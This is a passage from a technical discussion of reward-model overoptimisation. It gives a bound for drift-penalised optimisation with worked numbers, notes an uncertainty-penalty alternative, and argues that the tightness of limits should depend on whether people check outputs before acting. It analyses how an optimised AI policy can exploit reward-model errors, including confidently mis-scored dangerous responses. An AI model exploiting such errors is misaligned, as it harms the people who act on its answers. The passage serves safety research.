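$$\frac{\beta}{2}(C - 1) + \varepsilon\left(\sqrt{C} + \sqrt{1 + \frac{R}{\beta}}\right)$$

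where $\beta$ is the price of drift, $C$ is the other policy's coverage coefficient, $\varepsilon$ is the typical error in the scores and $R$ is their range. With $C = 3$, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $R = 1$, the bound is 0.46 for $\beta = 0.02$, 0.35 for $\beta = 0.1$ and 0.67 for $\beta = 0.5$. A limit can therefore be too loose as well as too strict. For a policy that always proposes the one-in-a-million cure, $C$ is a million and the bound says nothing useful, so the objection stands in the case where it matters most.

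*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead lowers the scores of responses whose reward estimates are uncertain. It does not restrict how far the choice can move from the reference policy, so a rare response can be chosen if its score is reliable. But this protects only against errors that show up as uncertainty, and a reward model may give a dangerous response a high score with little uncertainty.

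How tight the limit on optimisation should be depends partly on whether anyone will check an output before it has an effect. Karwowski and colleagues recommend their method when avoiding a fall in true reward is essential. A team searching for new drugs can use a very loose limit, because laboratory tests should reject most bad candidates before any patient takes them. A person who asks a chat model whether two medicines are safe together may act on the answer within minutes.
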